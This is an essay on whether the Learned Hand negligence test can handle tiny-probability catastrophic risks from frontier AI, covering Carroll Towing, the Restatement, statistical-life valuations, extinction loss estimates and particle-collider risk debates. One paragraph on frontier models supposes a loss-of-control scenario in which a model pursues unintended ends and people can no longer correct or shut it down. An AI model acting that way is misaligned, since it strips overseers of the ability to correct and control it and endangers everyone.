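# The Learned Hand negligence test and low-probability catastrophic risks from AI

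## What the Hand formula says and how negligence law uses it

The Learned Hand formula is a test for negligence in American law. It says that a person is negligent if they leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. Lawyers know it from small accidents, such as a barge adrift in a harbor or a fire beside a railway line. In principle it also applies to a company that releases a very capable AI model, where the harm might be the death of most or all of humanity and experts disagree about its probability, which may be tiny. Whether the test gives a usable answer in that case depends on what its terms mean, which courts and scholars worked out on ordinary cases.

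### The barge and the absent bargee

The formula is named after Learned Hand, a judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York. It comes from that court's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour that belonged to the United States. Conners Marine Company owned the barge and employed an attendant, or bargee, to look after it. Five more barges were moored outside it, forming a tier that extended into the river. A tug came to remove a barge from the neighboring tier, and its crew had to throw off a line connecting the two tiers to reach it. A deckhand and a harbormaster first went aboard to check the mooring lines and readjusted them carelessly. The whole tier broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom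 of the *Anna C*. The barge spilled its flour and sank.

Two tugs close by had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had gone ashore at five o'clock the afternoon before, twenty-one hours earlier, and gave the court a false story to explain his absence. Hand accepted that the bargee could not have stopped the barges from drifting, since the tug's men would have ignored any protest. But a bargee on board could have called for help and prevented the sinking. The court therefore used what became the most famous test of negligence to decide whether Conners, the injured party, had taken proper care of its own barge. If it had not, it would have to bear part of the loss.

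Hand went through the earlier cases on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained this by saying that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depends on whether

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the inequality. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that a bargee must be free to leave the barge at times. He said he was holding only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had some excuse for his absence. Conners had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

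### A worked example, and what P measures

Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, applies the test to an invented railway whose coal-fired engines set fire to crops. The chance of a fire in any year is 50%, and a fire does $200,000 of damage on average. The expected loss is the probability of a fire times the average damage, or $100,000 a year. The railway can fit spark arresters, electrify the line, or carry a water tank, which doesn't prevent fires but keeps them smaller. Pandya presents two versions of the problem, each with a different price for the arresters.

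| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Chance of fire | Expected fire loss | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Spark arresters at the low price | $35,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Spark arresters at the high price | $50,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Electrification | $200,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 |
| Water tank | $15,000 | 50% | $87,500 | $12,500 |
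| High-price arresters with water tank | $65,000 | 30% | $10,500 | $89,500 |

The arresters cost $35,000 and save $40,000, so a railway that does without them is negligent. Electrification would end the fires, but it costs twice what it saves. A railway that fits the arresters and keeps its coal engines has therefore met the standard of care, although it will still burn crops about three years in ten and the farmers will bear that loss themselves.

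Whether the railway is negligent for not installing the $50,000 arresters depends on what P means. The arresters would lower the chance of a fire by 20 percentage points, which would reduce the expected loss by $40,000. That is less than they cost, so the railway is not negligent. Someone who reads the formula literally might instead take P to be the whole chance of a fire, which would make P × L $100,000 and the railway negligent.

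The second calculation is the right one. As Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, reasonable precautions seldom reduce a risk to zero, so P has to mean the drop in probability that one untaken precaution would bring. Strictly, then, the test is B < ΔP × L, where ΔP is that drop. Dividing B by L gives the break-even probability, the smallest drop that would justify the expense. For the more expensive arresters, it is 25 percentage points, but they reduce the probability by only 20.

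The result then depends heavily on which precaution the plaintiff names. Neither the more expensive arresters nor the water tank passes the Hand test alone, but together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500, so a plaintiff who would lose by pleading either one wins by pleading both. The burden also includes more than the purchase price. In another version of the problem, electrification costs only $35,000 to install and run but drives away railway enthusiasts whose tickets bring in $210,000 of profit, so Pandya counts its cost as $245,000.

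ΔP also depends on what other people do. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, imagine an accident with a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 loss. The injurer can prevent it for $60, and the victim can halve its probability for $40. If the victim does nothing, the injurer's $60 would save $100, so failing to spend it is negligent. If the victim has already spent the $40, the expected loss is only $50, so the injurer is not negligent for failing to spend $60. The standard economic model avoids this dependence by defining each side's duty on the assumption that the other behaves efficiently. The cheapest way to deal with this accident is for the injurer alone to act, so under that model the injurer is negligent whatever the victim did. Feldman and Kim argue that Hand's own opinion took the other party's actual conduct as given.

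### Where the formula sits in a negligence claim

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. The course outline *Torts notes* lists what a plaintiff usually has to prove: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below it (breach), that the breach contributed to the harm (factual cause), that the harm lies within the scope of liability, and that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind for which the law gives a remedy. The Hand formula tests only for breach, so a defendant can fail it and still owe nothing. In *Carroll Towing*, the bargee's absence reduced what Conners could recover for the sinking but not for the collision, because a bargee on board would not have prevented the collision.

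The most influential modern statement of the law is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Institute adopted the part on physical and emotional harm in 2010 (Steenson, 2023). A Restatement binds a court only if the court chooses to follow it. Section 3 defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances and lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. In *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, Zipursky (2009) reads this as the Hand formula stated without algebra.

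The word "foreseeable" means that a jury must judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand. The fact that disaster followed does not by itself show that the odds were worse than they looked. A defendant who never thought about the danger can still be liable, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The official comments add that reasonable care sometimes requires finding out how likely an injury is, which matters for anyone who sells a product whose dangers nobody has measured.

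The Restatement also moves foreseeability from the question of duty to the question of breach. Under Section 7, people whose conduct risks physical harm to others are presumed to owe them reasonable care, and a judge can make an exception for a class of cases only by stating a reason of principle or policy. Because judges decide duty and juries normally decide breach, a defendant in a court that follows the Restatement has to persuade the jury that a danger was far-fetched, unless the evidence is so thin that reasonable minds could not differ.

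Section 29 further limits the scope of liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Lawyers call this the harm-within-the-risk rule. Zipursky gives the textbook example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father was negligent because the child might fire the gun, but he is not liable for the bruised foot, which an unloaded gun could as easily have caused.

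### Whether the formula is the law

According to Perry (2024), the predominant view is that negligence liability under the Hand formula exists to encourage efficient conduct. Richard Posner, a law professor at Chicago who later became a federal judge, made this reading famous with a 1972 article, *A Theory of Negligence*. In the railway example, if the company must pay for the fires that arresters would have prevented, an expected $40,000 a year, it will buy the arresters at $35,000. If they cost $50,000, the law excuses the company for going without them, so it won't buy them. Society thus gets the precautions that are worth their price and no others. Posner held that courts had decided cases this way, mostly without saying so, long before Hand wrote the test down. Even scholars who share the goal of efficiency doubt that the formula is a good way to reach it. Weil, for example, objects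 that the test does nothing to limit how much of a risky activity people engage in.

Richard Wright, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, denies that courts decide cases this way. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counted 150 citations of *Carroll Towing* by American courts from 1947 to July 2002, including a single passing reference by the Supreme Court. Of the 57 from federal appeals courts, 25 came from the Seventh Circuit after Posner had joined it. Standard jury instructions almost never contain the test. Hand referred to it in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and on Wright's reading he never decided a case by it. In *Carroll Towing*, any genuine excuse for the attendant's absence would have cleared the owner, however great the danger, whereas comparing B with P × L makes the result depend on how great the danger is. In 1948 and 1949 the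 same court excused absent attendants on very similar facts, citing *Carroll Towing* but not its formula.

Wright thinks courts really ask who is putting whom at risk, and for whose benefit. Most people consider it wrong to expose strangers to a substantial danger for one's own profit, even if the profit exceeds the expected injury, and juries sometimes award punitive damages against companies that do it. A count of citations can miss courts that weigh the same factors without naming the case. Wright grants that a significant number of courts recite some balancing test, but finds that the test almost never explains the result.

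Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, agrees with Wright about Posner but disagrees with him about the formula, which Keating thinks is easy to find in appellate decisions, by name or in substance, and changed the law for the better. Nineteenth-century courts tended to accept that a business was careful enough if it did what others in the trade did. The formula gave judges a way to ask whether the custom of a whole trade was careful enough. It fits best where the risky conduct recurs and there is time to plan it, as with most decisions about selling a product. Keating rejects the assumption that every burden and every injury can be valued on a single scale. Hand also rejected it, writing in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the decision always involves a "choice between incommensurables", which the law leaves to a jury.

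Courts sometimes have figures to put into the formula. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a recent article on how to apply the test when many people are affected, describes a suit against Scripto, a maker of cigarette lighters. The plaintiff compared the $50 million cost of childproofing the lighters with $200–270 million of avoidable deaths and injuries, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find negligence. But the article questions whether adding up everyone's burdens and everyone's losses is the right first step, and proposes first comparing the person who bears the heaviest burden with the person who faces the greatest expected loss. In the lighter case, the burden was a few cents per buyer, and the expected loss to a household with children was far larger.

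In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), his last word on the formula, Hand restated the equation and argued that its factors mostly cannot be measured. He wrote that only the burden of care can ever be estimated numerically, and often not even that. In his view, the possible injuries vary too widely to pin down, and the statistics that might yield a probability are never available. He called attempts at measurement "illusory" and useful, if at all, for directing attention to whichever factor decides the case. In *Moisan*, a truck had skidded on a frozen patch of road and injured a passenger, who could recover only for "gross" negligence. The deciding factor was probability, and the passenger lost because Hand judged the chance of the truck leaving the road to be slight.

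Posner conceded much of this in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (1987), a Seventh Circuit case. A guest attacked by an intruder in her hotel room argued that the hotel should have had better locks, more guards or a walkway closed to the public. The jury found for the hotel, and the appeals court let the verdict stand. Posner presented the Hand formula as the most precise analysis of negligence, but admitted that the parties do not ordinarily give juries the information to put numbers on it. He added that jurors may have to intuit the factors instead of measuring them for many years. Researchers have since studied this process with mock jurors.

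Posner, Keating and the later Hand agree on what a jury should consider, but differ on whether anyone can or should multiply the probability of harm by the size of the loss. This difference mattered little in the hotel case, because people have some experience of burglars and locks, and a rough judgment is good enough. Intuition is a much poorer guide to a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented loss, so the answer there may depend almost entirely on whether the court does the multiplication.

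### Frontier models and the terms of the test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who worry about catastrophe from such models mostly have in mind misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a model might help a small group make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. In loss of control, a model pursues ends that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Either could cause losses ranging from mass death to extinction. No market or jury has ever set a price on extinction, and nobody would be left to sue afterward. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so Hand's complaint about missing statistics applies fully to P. ΔP is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how far one more month of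 testing, or one more safeguard, would lower a probability that is itself in dispute, while other companies release models of their own. B includes the revenue a company loses by holding a model back and the benefits its would-be users lose, which might include medical research that saves lives.

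## Putting a figure on the loss of humanity

In the Hand formula, the burden (B) and the loss (L) must be in the same units, and a company counts its burden in dollars. American regulators already put a dollar figure on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The simplest way to estimate L is to multiply that figure by the number of people alive.

### The value of a statistical life

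Regulators call their figure the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million.

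Economists estimate how much people value safety by asking them or by observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley describe both methods in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The relevant choices include buying smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or insisting on higher pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on the wage data.

The EPA warns that the $10 million in its example does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Payments for small risks cannot simply be scaled up to large ones. Growiec and Prettner calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a typical person would give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Scaling that up to a 100% risk would require the person to give up at least seven times what they consume, which is impossible.

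This matters less to the Hand formula than it might seem, because the formula only uses L multiplied by a probability. If releasing a model adds a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, then at $13 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $13 to each person. L is therefore the number that gives the right payment for avoiding a small risk when multiplied by that risk, not an estimate of what humanity would pay to escape certain extinction.

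The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Multiplying a round $13 million, slightly below both current figures, by 8.2 billion people gives about $107 quadrillion, which can be rounded to $100 quadrillion (10¹⁷ dollars) as a working figure for L. This is nearly a thousand times the world's annual output. The HHS range alone would allow anything from $54 quadrillion to $176 quadrillion.

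These are American values, and richer people pay more for safety. Kearsley raises the value of a statistical life over time in proportion to earnings. Applying the same rule across countries, which HHS does not do, values each life at about 166 times its country's yearly output per person. With world output at around $110 trillion a year, L falls to about $18 quadrillion, a sixth of the working figure.

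A court might well refuse to value foreigners' lives this way. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, looked for a decision that let drivers take less care in poor neighborhoods than in rich ones and found none, even though courts award more for lost income when the victim earned more. Porat and Tabbach propose valuing life regardless of wealth. But equal treatment only requires using the same value for everyone, and that value need not be the American one. Valuing every life at the world average of about $2.2 million gives the same $18 quadrillion.

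### Posner's $600 trillion and its critics

Posner reached a much lower total in *Catastrophe* (2004), his book on risks that could end civilization. He started with a value of about $5 million per statistical life, taken from studies of wages, and cut it to $50,000 because he thought people care disproportionately little about very small risks. He multiplied that by the six billion people then alive to get $300 trillion, then doubled it to $600 trillion as a rough allowance for people who would never be born. He considered this figure very conservative and used it to question whether a particle collider on Long Island was worth running.

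Posner made the hundredfold cut only for risks below one in a million, with the odd result that some smaller catastrophes count as worse than extinction. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, goes through Posner's other calculations, including one for an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity. Because the yearly probability is about 1 in 250,000, Posner used $2 million a life and put the loss at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone. His figure for a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans, $1 quadrillion, is also higher than his figure for extinction.

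Parson rejects all three of Posner's reasons for the cut. Posner observed that the wage studies do not cover such tiny risks. They hardly could, because at $5 million a life a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5, and a gap in the data is no evidence that the value falls. Posner also cited research in which people ignore small risks. People do ignore some, but they tend to overestimate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and a catastrophe caused by AI could be all of these. Finally, Posner argued that because people demand disproportionately more money as a risk of death becomes large, perhaps they demand disproportionately less as it becomes very small. Parson replies that standard theory accounts for the rise at large risks and implies a constant value per life below a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000. With a conventional value of life, Posner's total would be 40 to 100 times higher,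 or $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion, depending on how one treats differences in wealth between countries.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, makes a simpler objection. He was writing about lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which the plaintiffs feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He argues that a death is no less of a loss because it was unlikely. A peach with a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal germ either carries it or doesn't, and anyone it kills is as dead as if the odds had been one in three. If people care too little about tiny risks, Johnson considers that a mistake that cost-benefit analysis should help us avoid.

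Johnson is right that the formula already multiplies L by P, so reducing L because P is small looks like counting the same fact twice. But this does not fully refute Posner's argument, because the value of a statistical life only summarizes what people pay to avoid small risks. If people really paid a hundredth as much per unit of risk when the risk was one in a million, the method would value a life at $50,000. Parson's reply is stronger because it addresses Posner's premise about what people pay, for which Parson finds no good evidence.

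Johnson recalculates the total without the cut. At $5 million for each of six billion people, the loss is $30 quadrillion. To include future generations, he values a year of life at $129,000 and assumes that Earth's population would stay at six billion until the Sun destroys the planet in five billion years. That comes to $3.87 septillion (3.87 × 10²⁴), more than six billion times Posner's figure. He also tries an infinite value, but then any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite.

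Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little use here. He accepts that governments have good reasons to price lives when they write safety rules, but doesn't think those reasons apply to the end of humanity. But the spread in the estimates is less alarming than it looks, because most of it comes from counting people who might live billions of years from now. Without Posner's cut, the totals for people alive today differ by a factor of about six.

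### Why the recoverable damages may be zero

Johnson also shows how L could be zero. Under the common law, which judges have built up case by case, nobody can recover damages for a death as such. Legislatures have partly filled this gap with wrongful-death statutes, which let relatives sue for their own losses, and survival actions, which let the dead person's estate sue for pain suffered before the death. But a defendant who instantly kills someone with no family generally owes nothing. If everyone on Earth died at once, nobody would have suffered beforehand and no relatives would remain, so there would be no damages to recover.

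Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, agrees that the common law and the vast majority of wrongful-death statutes award nothing for the victim's own loss of life. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that because tort law does not try to price a life from the victim's point of view, the threat of damages deters too little, and direct regulation has to make up the difference.

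The damages that could be recovered therefore do not rise steadily with the size of a catastrophe. If a disaster killed five billion people, about three billion would survive, and many of them would have claims for lost relatives, which together would far exceed what any company could pay. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

### Whether L means damages or harm

When a court asks whether a company breached its duty, L might mean either the damages that plaintiffs could recover or all the harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. If it means recoverable damages, the test would not require a company to spend anything to prevent instant extinction, because no plaintiffs would survive to recover them.

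The best support for using recoverable damages is what Porat calls the alignment principle. Courts normally count the same risks when they set the standard of care as when they award damages, and Porat argues that departures from it often give people the wrong incentives. If courts followed the principle strictly, they would leave out of L any harm for which nobody could recover damages.

But Porat himself doesn't go that far. He observes that courts consider some harms, such as emotional harm, when setting the standard of care even though victims often cannot recover damages for them, and he thinks courts are right to do so in at least some cases. A court could also make damages match the standard of care by awarding more damages, without lowering the standard.

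Geistfeld's reply to Porat uses death as a main example. Everyone has a duty to take care not to kill people, although the law does not compensate the lost life. In Geistfeld's view, the law puts prevention first because money cannot compensate the dead, so it doesn't let people choose to be careless and pay for the consequences. Courts can impose punitive damages on those who try, and the state may prosecute them for criminal negligence. The value of a harm in the standard of care can therefore be much greater than its value in damages.

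The wording of the main authorities also favors Geistfeld. Hand wrote about the gravity of the injury, and Section 3 of the Restatement refers to the foreseeable severity of the harm. Neither mentions what a plaintiff could recover. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, a further response to Porat, points out another difference between the two inquiries. The Hand formula discounts a harm by its probability, while a negligent defendant pays for all the harm that occurred.

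Reading L as recoverable damages would also produce absurd results in ordinary cases. A driver would have more reason to avoid breaking the leg of a stranger with no family than to avoid killing that stranger. In a breach inquiry, L almost certainly means foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone could recover damages for it. But the authorities for this reading concern people who are alive at the time, usually one or a few, and it remains open how much further L extends.

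### Future generations, discounting and borders

Negligence law deals with injuries to people, and someone who is never conceived has not been injured in any ordinary sense, so a court has good reason to leave future generations out of L. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-run future, often argue that future generations matter most. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is that an enormous number of good lives would never happen.

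Shulman and Thornley object that this argument could justify policies too demanding for a democratic government to adopt, such as paying researchers to stay out of slightly risky fields, building sealed underground colonies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund such projects. The Hand formula would be just as demanding. With L at $3.87 septillion, a company would be negligent if it refused to spend $1 billion to lower the risk of extinction by one part in a quadrillion.

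L can also include the value that people alive today place on future generations. The EPA notes that many people will pay more for safety if others benefit as well. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund projects for the distant future as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. A court that took this approach would add to L only what living people would pay for humanity to continue.

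Agencies also discount future losses, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. If everyone died ten years from now, the working figure of $100 quadrillion would shrink to $74 quadrillion at 3% or $51 quadrillion at 7%. If it happened a century from now, the figures would be about $5 quadrillion and $115 trillion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, too, the results depend much less on the rate when extinction is immediate. Discounting therefore makes little difference to a danger that would arrive within a decade of a model's release.

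Discounting greatly reduces the weight of future generations. Johnson's $3.87 septillion counts every year at full value. At a discount rate of 3%, the same life-years are worth about $26 quadrillion, slightly less than his total for the people alive in 2009. With today's population and Kearsley's current value of $611,000 for a year of life, they are worth about $170 quadrillion, less than twice the working figure. By this method, Posner's doubling was a reasonable allowance for future generations.

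Discounting may be unfair to future people. Agencies discount because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and because people prefer good things sooner. Neither reason clearly makes a life in 2500 less valuable than one today, yet at an annual rate of 3%, one death now outweighs a million deaths then.

A court must also decide whether to count deaths abroad. American agencies have traditionally focused on benefits to Americans. On that basis, L would be 330 million people at $13 million each, or $4.3 quadrillion, about 4% of the working figure. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their main calculation, but they see a case for including foreigners, noting that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. The factors in the Restatement have no geographical limit, and it is hard to see why a driver near a border should take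 less care toward people on the other side.

The table gives the break-even probability under each of these choices for a precaution that costs $1 billion.

| Basis for L | Total loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable damages for instant extinction | $0 | None, since no reduction is worth the cost |
| Posner | $600 trillion | 1 in 600,000 |
| Americans only, at $13 million each | $4.3 quadrillion | 1 in 4.3 million |
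| Everyone alive, adjusted for income | $18 quadrillion | 1 in 18 million |
| Johnson, people alive in 2009 | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 30 million |
| Everyone alive, at about $13 million each | $100 quadrillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Johnson, the next five billion years | $3.87 septillion | 1 in 3.9 quadrillion |

### Whether present lives are enough

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

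The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, roughly the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

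These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that reduction, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best ratio of prevention spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

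- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- the risk itself
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones's rough values for these are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give a ratio of 1.8%. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output a year, even if we give future generations no weight. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

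Neither calculation uses a measured effect of prevention. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They judge that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as we know. Their figure is also for a national program, while the Hand formula applies to a single precaution that one company failed to take, and that precaution may reduce the risk by far less.

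Their argument still helps a plaintiff, who can leave out everyone not yet born and claim an L of about $100 quadrillion. The plaintiff doesn't need to allege extinction either, since five billion deaths at $13 million a life come to $65 quadrillion, most of the working figure. Parson adds that for some risks, disasters short of the worst may account for the largest share of the expected loss, so a court that considered only extinction could leave out most of the danger.

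## Multiplying a very large loss by a very small probability

With L at about $100 quadrillion, the Hand formula can make a company negligent for ignoring a risk far too small to measure. One response is that catastrophes deserve more attention than they get. Another is that multiplying such a large loss by such a small probability gives an unreliable result. Lawyers and physicists have debated this problem using actual numbers for particle colliders, and economists have debated it in relation to climate change.

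### How small a reduction in risk is enough

The table gives the break-even probability, B divided by L, for three burdens, using Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction and the working figure of $100 quadrillion.

| Burden (B) | L = $600 trillion | L = $100 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1 million |

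A million dollars might pay a small team to test a model for a few months. At the working figure, a company that refused to spend it would be negligent if the tests would have lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100 billion. No expert could prove or rule out that the tests would do this much. At the other end of the table, a reduction of 1 in a million would justify spending $100 billion, which is more than all but a handful of companies make in profit in a year.

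Both sides of the comparison must cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, makes this point about tsunamis. Moving people away from low-lying coasts would save many lives, but one must compare the yearly cost with the yearly expected loss, not the total. Similarly, a safeguard that costs a developer $1 billion a year has to lower each year's risk by at least 1 in 100 million to justify its cost.

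Some people would say that the loss of humanity has no finite price. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the slightest reduction in risk would then justify any expense. Johnson illustrates the strange results with the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had concluded that black holes from the collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A court's decision about the collider would depend on what probability it took that phrase to mean. If the probability is zero, Johnson puts the expected loss at zero (strictly, zero times infinity is undefined). If it is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite.

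An infinite L also makes it impossible to compare two actions that both carry some risk of extinction. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying humanity, and delaying it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of holding up a vaccine that humanity needs to survive. Releasing and delaying the model would both have an infinite expected loss. A finite L avoids this problem, but if L is very large, tiny probabilities still decide most cases.

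### The collider calculations

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. In *Catastrophe*, Posner calculated whether the collider was worth this risk. Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly different inputs.

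| | Posner's inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of construction and operation | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Loss, after discounting | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | $100 million loss | $1.1 billion gain |

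Posner admitted that his figure for the benefits, $250 million a year, was arbitrary. Johnson used $350 million instead, and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. Both adjustments are small and as easy to defend as Posner's figures, but they change the result from a waste of money to what Johnson calls a smashing success. He concludes that the inputs are too uncertain for the answer to mean anything.

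Johnson's $180 trillion seems to leave out Posner's doubling for people who would never be born. With the doubling, the loss is about $350 trillion and the gain about $950 million, so the result still changes sign. Most of the change comes from raising the research benefits. Raising only those benefits gives a gain of $800 million, while lowering only the value of a life gives $50 million.

In the Hand formula, the burden of closing the collider is the net benefit that society would give up. Posner's figures put this at $400 million, which makes the break-even probability 1 in 1.25 million. He assumed a risk of 1 in 1 million, which is so close to break-even that a small change to an input can reverse the result. At the working figure for L, the same risk has an expected loss of $100 billion, about 77 times the net benefit even on Johnson's figures, so small changes to the benefits would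 not affect the result. The fragility that Johnson found is therefore partly due to the low dollar value Posner placed on human life. With a higher value, the result depends almost entirely on the probability, which Posner also assumed.

Physicists had tried to put an upper limit on that probability using evidence from nature. One team relied on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray strikes, which cause collisions somewhat like those in the collider. Another, Dar and colleagues, used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode, and concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during ten years of experiments was below 2 in 100 million. They called this a safe and stringent bound.

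*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2002) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If people dislike gambling with lives, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the expected number. The first version of the other team's paper had described a much weaker bound, 1 in 5,000, as a comfortable margin of error. The team removed the remark after Kent criticized it.

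The figure of 120 comes from a bound, which is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude. The true risk may be zero, and Kent says it is zero if current physics is right. But he thinks that when everyone's life is at stake, people should judge a bound by supposing that the risk really is that high, unless they have other grounds for reassurance. At the working figure for L, a risk of 2 in 100 million has an expected loss of $2 billion, which exceeds either estimate of the collider's net benefit. The bound alone would therefore not have shown that running the collider was reasonable, but it would not have shown negligence either, because a plaintiff has to prove that a risk exists, not just that nobody has ruled it out.

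Kent also proposes a limit on acceptable risk. British guidelines on radioactive waste set a maximum yearly risk of one in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling this to six billion deaths gives a yearly limit of about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), which Kent lowers to 10⁻²² if future generations count. These limits are far stricter than the Hand formula. With L at $100 quadrillion, a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ has an expected loss of only $100 a year, which the benefits of almost any useful activity would outweigh. Kent grants that cost-benefit analysis might show his limits to be too strict, but says a project's defenders would then have to argue that its benefits justify the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible.

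### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The collider argument was about a single outcome, the end of the world. Most dangers have many possible outcomes, and the expected loss depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. People's heights follow a normal distribution, in which extremes are too rare to matter much. Share prices have a fat tail, meaning extremes are much more common. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports that the S&P 500 once rose by 50% in a month. If its monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise in 150 years would have been about 16%. Pandemics and wars also have fat tails.

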